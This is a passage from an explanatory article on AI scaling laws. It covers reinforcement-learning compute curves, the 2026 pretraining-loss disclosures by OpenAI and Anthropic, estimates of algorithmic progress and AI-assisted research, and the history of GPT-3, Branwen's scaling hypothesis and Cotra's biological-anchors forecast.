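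Khatri and colleagues chose this curve because it gave steadier fits than a power law and a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Well past the midpoint, however, the gap between the pass rate and the ceiling shrinks almost as a power law with exponent B. Their best method had a B of about 2, so ten times the compute would cut the gap by a factor of 100. In pretraining, the same increase removes only about a third of the reducible loss. Pass rates and losses are different measures, but the comparison shows why a single run of reinforcement learning can improve a model quickly and then stall.

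Khatri and colleagues used the curve from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run to predict its results up to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the measurements closely followed the prediction. As with the Bell Labs networks of 1993, a method that was ahead early on was sometimes behind later. For example, training on small batches of problems gave faster progress at first but levelled off at a lower performance.

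Developers can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, and allowing longer reasoning raised it too. A larger pretrained model had a much higher ceiling and overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute. Better pretraining therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive. Each curve describes one model practising repeatedly on one set of about 53,000 problems, so new problems or a better method might still bring gains after the curve flattens.

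### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. One test is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it eventually solves every problem that the trained model solves, training may only have raised the chance of success on each attempt.

Further training can reduce the number of problems a pretrained model can solve when given many attempts. Suppose the model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After further training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 10.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first.

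In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) often found this pattern when they trained Qwen and Gemma models, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both the success rate on one attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

They also compared the strategies each model used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24 for the original model. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in its 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, since the original model might have used them if it had given another hundred answers. Cheng and colleagues show that a change in how often a model uses its existing strategies would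 be enough to explain both the gains and the losses.

Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, that is valuable. A person who asks a question once gains little from a right answer that would appear in one attempt out of a thousand.

### Equal loss, different capability

Anthropic published its own loss record in December 2026, in reply to OpenAI's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares loss with capability for both companies' models. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

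| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's losses are not comparable with Anthropic's because each company used its own data and units. Comparing models within each company is close to an experiment that holds pretraining fixed. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, probably because OpenAI built them on the same pretrained model or on nearly identical ones. If so, the 15.5-point difference between them must come from later training and longer reasoning. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points in eight months with no visible change in loss.

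GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. GPT-4.5 also looks better in the table than it did in reviews. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, the other OpenAI model in the table that did not reason at length, which was more than a year's progress at the pace before 2024. Some of that gain may come from improvements in later training, so we can't tell from the table how much the lower loss contributed.

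Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss across the industry, so he had a reason to stress what loss leaves out. But the most striking loss figures are OpenAI's own, and other measurements support his point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score has grown faster since April 2024, and that this faster growth began roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. The timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI previewed o1 five months later.

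The gains were also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of its four measures, which was based on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. An index made largely of tests with checkable answers may therefore overstate how much models improved on other tasks.

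### Will these gains run out?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in essays in 2025 that progress from reinforcement learning and long reasoning would be expensive to sustain. He estimated from OpenAI's published charts that multiplying reinforcement-learning compute by ten improves results about as much as letting a model reason for three times as long. He also argued that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from longer answers, which users pay for every time. A larger pretrained model also costs more to run, but it doesn't need thousands of extra tokens for each question.

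Ord argues that reinforcement learning takes so much compute because it provides little information. If a model writes 10,000 tokens and then learns only whether its final answer was right, it receives at most one bit. In pretraining, the same 10,000 tokens would provide 10,000 predictions to correct. This comparison measures the amount of information, not its usefulness. One bit about whether a proof works may be more useful to a mathematician than many bits about the wording of web pages.

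The early increases in reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning uses 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by about a third. Multiplying it by ten again makes that new total about 3.5 times as large. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an online discussion of METR's measurements, attributes the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale. On this view, the catch-up would bring the longer-term trend forward by less than a year in total.

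Such a one-time gain could be a single jump, which would leave the later rate of progress unchanged, or a lasting increase in the rate. The capability index shows a lasting increase. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observed in late 2026 that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each then stayed roughly constant. This pattern would fit reinforcement learning speeding up Anthropic's progress later than OpenAI's, although other people credit AI coding assistants for Anthropic's acceleration. The pattern doesn't show how long either company can keep up the faster rate.

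Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes Ord's concern about cost. One way to test that concern is to compare the doubling time of the cost of running models on METR's tasks with the doubling time of the time horizon. If the cost doubles more slowly, an hour's worth of human work is getting cheaper for AI to do, even if the longest tasks cost more in total.

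Developers can also train a model on the results of long reasoning or search, so that it needs less computation when it is used. AlphaZero trains its network on the moves that its search selects, so the network later plays better with less search. DeepSeek similarly trained smaller models on the reasoning of R1. Some of the computation is then done once, during training, instead of every time the model is used.

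Progress stayed fast through November 2026, but pretraining loss had also begun to fall much faster that year, so the pace of progress doesn't settle whether capability can grow without a lower loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate gains from lower loss from other gains. He collected 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one. He then used a simple formula to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its log-perplexity and release date.

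The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best score among open-weight models rose by 13.3. Models with equally good pretraining therefore improved about 52% as fast as the leading open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. According to Ivanov, critics of OpenAI's record complain that newer models simply train on more code. His result hardly changed when he measured perplexity on web text instead of computer code, which partly answers that complaint.

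OpenAI gained the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 in less than a year, which would take more than two years at 6.9 points a year. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the index differ, but it suggests that the introduction of reasoning brought an unusually large gain, followed by slower progress that had not stopped by mid-2026.

Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to closed models, especially if a limit on perplexity forced developers to put all their effort into later training. Developers of open models can also train them on answers from stronger systems, an advantage that the leading closed models may lack. Part of the open models' improvement at fixed perplexity may therefore depend on another company's better pretraining.

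## How much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods?

Ivanov estimates that about half of the open models' progress is tied to lower perplexity. Developers can lower perplexity by using more compute for pretraining, or by finding designs, training procedures and data that achieve more with the same compute. Researchers call these improvements in methods and data "algorithmic progress". A new generation of models usually has both more compute and better methods, so separating their effects requires an experiment or a statistical model.

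### Methods as a multiplier on compute

Researchers usually measure the contribution of better methods by how much extra compute would have had the same effect. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the newer model. If they would have needed 10^26 FLOP, the 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. Effective compute, measured in 2025 FLOP, has then risen tenfold, which is a factor of 3 from more compute multiplied by a factor of about 3.3 from better methods.

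Outsiders don't have a company's internal curves. They have published results from many groups and years, so they fit one scaling law to all of them and add a term for time. Applied to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the idea looks like this:

L = E + A/(N × g^t)^α + B/(D × h^t)^β

Here t is the number of years since a starting date. Each year, new methods make a parameter g times as effective as before and a training token h times as effective. If g is 1.5 and h is 2, a model does as well as one from the previous year with 1.5 times the parameters and twice the tokens. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, N × D, so a year of better methods helps as much as tripling the compute.

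The formula assumes that methods improve at a steady rate and help small and large models equally. It is also hard to fit because later models tend to be larger, so the fit can easily attribute gains from size to better methods.

### Estimates for images and text

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown tracked how much training compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less than AlexNet had in 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period. Progress was faster in some other fields, such as translation, where the Transformer surpassed a three-year-old system with 61 times less training compute.

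Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed target shows only how much easier an old task has become. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a scaling law with a time term to many image classifiers. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

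For language, the standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted scaling laws that included terms for time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Better methods therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The Transformer alone was equivalent to using between 3 and 46 times as much compute. Ho and colleagues still concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the overall improvement.

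More recent figures also suggest that compute contributed more than better methods. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has doubled every five months since 2020, which is about fivefold growth a year. Performance per dollar has grown by only 49% a year, so most of the increase must come from larger budgets. Compute doubles about 2.4 times a year and better methods add the equivalent of 1.5 more doublings, so compute accounts for about 60% of the growth in effective compute. Using the ends of Ho and colleagues' interval for methods changes that share to 50% or 74%. These shares are rough because the estimates for compute and methods cover different periods.

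### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), tested whether known inventions could account for such rapid progress. They started with an estimate from Ho and colleagues' work that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that the compute needed halved about every nine months. They then removed important innovations from small modern models to measure how much compute each one saved. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and published estimates for other innovations added less than another factor of 10. The total was under 100, which left most of the estimated progress unexplained.

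Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by training models at several scales. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute because the two designs had different scaling exponents. If, hypothetically, loss fell as C^−0.05 with an old method and C^−0.06 with a new one, where C is compute, the old method would need compute proportional to C^1.2 to match the new one. The new method's advantage would therefore grow as C^0.2, so a twofold advantage at one scale would become twentyfold at 100,000 times the compute.

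Extrapolating to the largest training runs makes it possible to account for a 6,930-fold gain from better methods. About nine-tenths of that gain came from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and from Kaplan and colleagues' split between model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' split. The benefit of the better split also grows with scale.

The extrapolation goes far beyond any LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so the 6,930-fold estimate is much less certain than the small-scale result. But if they are broadly right, someone training a small model gained less than a hundredfold from eleven years of research, and much of the gain at the frontier existed only because developers also had far more compute. The standard formula would then be wrong to treat compute and methods as separate contributions that can be multiplied together.

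Better training text is another part of algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because loss depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text. At 10^19 FLOP, the better data was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and the better models a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were mostly independent, which suggests a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than Ho and colleagues' central estimate, as expected for models this small from Gundlach and colleagues' results.

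Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also argue that research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measuring the compute saved at a small scale does not capture that benefit.

### OpenAI's loss record

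The best recent evidence on pretraining comes from the AI companies. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code that had been kept out of training. The figures below are OpenAI's, as reported by overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and by 机器之心.

| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
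| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines for METR that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit. METR puts the ratio at roughly 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

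The result also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than the OpenAI models released shortly before and after it. The lowest loss achieved by any model so far fell from 0.99 at the end of 2022 to 0.876 in February 2025, or about 0.05 a year, and then to 0.761 by November 2026, or about 0.07 a year. By this measure, progress was only about 1.3 times as fast in the later period. The rapid fall within 2026 still needs explaining, because Zvi notes that GPT-5.5 had a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, so the whole improvement from 0.876 to 0.761 came after GPT-5.5. But over the four years, the record looks more like a long pause followed by a quick recovery than a permanent change of pace.

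### Anthropic's loss record

Anthropic replied with its own curve in December. These are the main points on it, as 机器之心 lists them:

| Model | Date | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 |
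| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because OpenAI and Anthropic used different test texts and units. Claude's lower numbers are therefore not evidence that Anthropic's models predict text better than OpenAI's. Units alone could account for a threefold difference, since a loss of 0.904 nats per token equals 0.301 nats per character on text that averages three characters per token.

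Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 0.023 a year from there to Opus 5.5. Among the three internal models it fell by 0.013 in three months, or about 0.05 a year, but three points are very little evidence. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026, though a less clear one than in OpenAI's, and attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

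### How much compute is a lower loss worth?

A scaling law can convert the fall in loss into effective compute. Kaplan and colleagues' law has an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. Going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would therefore take

(0.904/0.761)^(1/0.05) = 1.188^20 ≈ 31 times the compute

The two models appeared about 30 months apart. If compute doubled every five months, it would have grown 64-fold in that time. By this calculation, OpenAI's progress since GPT-4o needs no unusual explanation, although its timing is strange.

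The calculation assumes that a law fitted in 2020 to web text also describes OpenAI's code in 2026, that compute was split well between model size and training data for both models, and that the exponent still holds at a much larger scale. It also counts better methods as extra compute, so the figure of 31 includes both.

The answer would change considerably if the loss had an irreducible part, or floor. The same fall in loss would then be a larger share of the reducible part. The exponent would also be larger, because a curve looks shallower before its floor is subtracted. The last column uses 0.178, the exponent from the refitted Chinchilla formula, which includes a floor.

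| Assumed floor | Compute needed, exponent 0.05 | Compute needed, exponent 0.178 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 220 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 6,200 times | 12 times |
| 0.6 | 330,000 times | 36 times |

Most of the enormous estimates come from combining a floor with an exponent that was fitted without one. With a matching exponent, floors between 0.3 and 0.6 imply 5 to 36 times the compute. OpenAI has published neither the floor nor the exponent for its code, so nobody outside the company can narrow the range much. The chart of loss against training FLOP that Raschka requested would largely solve the problem.

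### More compute, or a delayed catch-up?

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's sudden improvement is that the company had fallen behind its own trend. In the pseudonymous post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Meanwhile, it accumulated research results and spare computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. OpenAI could then train several larger models in quick succession.

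This account fits the timing and the long flat stretch, and it predicts that the steep decline will slow once the spare compute is in use. gw does not claim to have proved it and calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat. The account explains Anthropic's curve less well, since that curve had no comparable pause.

Anthropic has also given evidence that compute was not the main cause of its own progress. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, used more than five times that limit. If both figures cover the same stages of training and the Claude models were at least as good as Grok 4, Anthropic's methods were at least five times as efficient as xAI's had been a year earlier.

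Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress now dominates, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. 机器之心 reports that he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial training text and reinforcement learning. The total for a single run leaves out the experiments and the production of artificial text, so a company that spends compute on finding better methods or writing better data will appear to have made progress without it. McCandlish's statement limits how much of the gain could have come from larger individual runs, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have made the same progress with fewer chips.

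Anthropic had a reason to make the disclosure, because American laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating developers and the company wants a lower threshold. But its statement is specific, and outside evaluators with access to the company could contradict it. The statement doesn't cover OpenAI, whose improvement may well owe more to larger training runs.

### Did AI speed up the research?

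AI systems may also be helping people find better methods. METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it examined this possibility in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a passage quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration in capability. AI assistance is one of several other possible explanations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

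Researchers at Anthropic disagreed about why progress sped up. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 whom METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a factor other than AI, which is redacted in the published report. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times its earlier rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached about twice the earlier rate.

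nostalgebraist, who suspects that reinforcement learning caused both companies' accelerations in capability, points out that coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's in 2024. But reinforcement learning cannot account for a lower pretraining loss, since it takes place after pretraining.

The dates also limit how much of the progress AI assistance can explain. The largest training runs last three to four months, according to gw, and researchers have to test new methods before a run begins. A model released in February or March 2026 therefore depended mostly on research from 2025 or earlier, when AI systems were less useful to researchers. AI assistance is a more plausible cause of the improvements later in the year.

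How far such help could feed on itself depends partly on the gains that need scale. Davidson describes models in which the outcome depends on a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, diminishing returns would slow progress. Past estimates of r may be too high, because some methods became more valuable only as compute grew. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods looked 3.3 times as efficient as those of 2025. But with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods might only match what the 2025 methods could do with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a 2.5-fold gain at constant compute.

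Davidson expects this error to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The error would be much larger in comparisons that span a decade, such as the one Gundlach and colleagues examined.

### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Zvi doubts this but takes it seriously because OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. A small test set makes each measured loss less certain. But OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so much of the error is shared and cancels when we compare two models.

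Zvi also mentions that the tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the chart may not correct for. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary. If it splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have a loss per token about 3% higher, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.877 on GPT-4's scale. Failing to correct for this would make the early part of the curve too flat by hiding progress made before 2024. It could not produce a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

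Ord also objects that newer models train on more code. Ivanov's results for open models partly answer this objection, but they may not apply to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 on different data, so a fault in OpenAI's test set probably cannot explain the whole acceleration. However, Anthropic's acceleration is too slight to rule out that OpenAI's is greatly exaggerated.

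### Why capability did not speed up as much

If better pretrained models make more capable systems, a sevenfold acceleration in the fall of the loss should have shown up in capability tests. According to Techkoll, METR found no matching break in early 2026 in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index, both of which kept rising quickly at their earlier pace.

Capability had accelerated earlier, when developers turned to reasoning models. On most of Epoch AI's measures, these models improved two to three times as fast as other models, while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed.

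In December, three METR researchers suggested as an explanation that capability depends both on the quality of the pretrained model and on how well a system uses many output tokens, for instance to reason at length. OpenAI's progress would then have come mainly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from pretraining in 2026. The indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so the scores reflect both kinds of improvement and could rise steadily while the balance between the two changed.

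METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its full reports. It is compatible with the models that have equal loss but unequal ability, though it requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up. Researchers could test it by giving OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2026 the same tasks with the same small limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss, improving little before 2026 and much faster afterwards.

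## How did scaling laws change the pursuit of artificial general intelligence?

OpenAI's training of GPT-3 was the first large investment based on a scaling law. Before 2020, a laboratory that wanted to spend millions of dollars on one network could point to the size of the brain or to successes such as AlexNet, but it couldn't predict the loss the network would reach. Kaplan and colleagues' curves made it possible to estimate that loss before training began.

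### The case for GPT-3

In the introduction to the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues cited the scaling study as evidence that loss falls smoothly as models grow, and noted that loss tracks performance on many tasks. They thought it plausible that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt would also grow with scale, because it requires a model to hold many skills in its parameters. They presented this as a hypothesis and trained eight sizes of model to test it.

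All ten researchers who wrote the scaling study also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, but OpenAI followed the study's results only partway. Under the study's fit, the best use of GPT-3's compute budget was a model of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens. OpenAI instead trained 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. That was closer to the optimum under the 2022 rule, which was about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

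### Paying for compute

In March 2019, ten months before the scaling study appeared, OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money. The company, OpenAI LP, was controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen attributes the restructuring to OpenAI's lack of a patron as rich as Google, which funded DeepMind.

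Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that building increasingly powerful AI took a lot of capital for computing power. Microsoft seems to have been motivated more by fear of Google than by any scaling curve. In a June 2019 email, later released in a US antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that the company was years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. It had needed about six months to train a copy of BERT, a Google language model, because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal.

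After 2020, scaling curves became part of the argument for investment. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, argues that scaling laws make large models a safer investment because a developer can predict the improvement in loss before paying for it. The paper also warns that nobody can predict which abilities will come with the lower loss.

Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling study, were among the people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed that models would keep improving with more compute and that scale alone would not make them safe. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained that year, Anthropic estimated that its next frontier model would cost $1 billion over 18 months and take about 10^25 FLOP to train. It also predicted that the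 companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

The sums have since grown. In October 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments in a securities filing of November 2026, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter. A pretraining law alone can't justify spending on this scale, because much of the computing serves customers and runs experiments, and its value depends on what people will pay for the models.

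### Branwen's scaling hypothesis

The belief behind such investments is much stronger than any fitted curve. Branwen published the best-known argument for it in May 2020, in response to GPT-3. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some network designs, such as the Transformer, can grow without a change of principle, much as a human brain resembles an enlarged primate brain.
2. Their loss keeps falling as they grow, and governments and large companies can afford to enlarge them much further.
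3. Human writing depends on logic, causes, physical facts and other people's intentions, so a perfect predictor of text would have to understand all of these.
4. A network learns the cheap regularities first. After that, only something like understanding can lower its loss further.
5. With enough varied data, a large network learns general rules, because memorising every case would take up more of its capacity.

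If all five hold, people can reach general intelligence by training ever larger networks on enough data.

The laws directly support the first two premises. One curve described Transformers of very different shapes, similar curves described models of images and video, and GPT-3's loss stayed close to the prediction. The other three premises concern what a network learns as its loss falls, which the laws do not describe.

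Branwen illustrated the fourth premise with rough figures for the loss per character. A program that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. After that, even improvements that matter a great deal to a reader lower the average loss only slightly. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People reach about 0.7 bits, so Branwen reasoned that whatever the models of 2020 still lacked, including common sense, had to lie in the gap between their loss and the human level.

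The gap was smaller than Branwen thought. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits per token and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by about a quarter. At roughly 4.2 characters per token, 1.73 nats comes to about 0.6 bits per character, which is already below the human figure. This comparison is loose because the texts differ, but an experiment by Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues also suggests that GPT-3 had passed humans. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), they found that people did worse at the task than even a small version of GPT-3.

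GPT-3 predicted text better than people do while lacking much of their common sense. A model that misses a few important inferences can still reach a low average loss by learning the statistics of millions of web pages. Branwen could answer that the hypothesis requires a model to match people on every text, including the rare hard passages, and not just on average. That defence is reasonable, but it means average loss can't measure how close a model is to general intelligence.

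Branwen projected in the essay that a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by roughly another 30%, but said that nobody knew what abilities this would bring. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to predict them by extending the benchmark results of the eight GPT-3 models. When OpenAI published its loss record in 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

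The essay also predicted how rivals would behave. Branwen thought DeepMind held a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which researchers must invent the parts of a mind one by one and can then scale up each part. He doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race, and in late October 2020 he still could not find another model close to GPT-3's size. But DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to December 2020, a year before the company published it, so the race had begun before outsiders could see it.

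### Forecasts in FLOP

Because scaling laws relate performance to compute, they raise the question of when there will be enough compute for a given level of performance. Cotra (2020) made the most detailed forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The project grew out of discussions with Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, though the conclusions were Cotra's own. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI notes in a guide to the report that the method treats compute as a key bottleneck.

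The main version of the calculation compares a neural network with the brain. These are its central values, rounded:

1. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Allow a machine ten times as much, or 10^16, and about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
2. Assume that the number of training examples grows as N^0.8, which is close to Kaplan and colleagues' N^0.74 for avoiding overfitting. Such a machine then needs about 6 × 10^14 examples.
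3. If the machine needs one second of experience to learn from each example, training takes 6 × 10^14 × 10^16, or about 10^31 FLOP.
4. If it must act for a whole day before it finds out how well it did, each example takes about 100,000 times as long, and training takes about 10^36 FLOP.

Cotra combined several such estimates with others, including one based on the computation a brain performs by adulthood (about 10^24 FLOP before adjustments) and one based on all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors (about 10^41 FLOP). She gave a 10% chance that all the estimates were too low.

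Cotra then estimated how much compute people could buy. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she assumed that the price would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, that spending would double every two years after that, and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Hadshar reports that Cotra's best guess was a probability of about 46% that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050.

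Cotra forecast compute well but underestimated how fast methods would improve. Her assumptions imply that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, matching Grok 4 with 2020 methods would have taken about 9 × 10^28 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the requirement in step 3, yet a year later GPT-6 Astra could finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Either the brain comparison overstates the compute required, or completing such tasks is still a long way from transforming the economy. In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast forward to about 2040.

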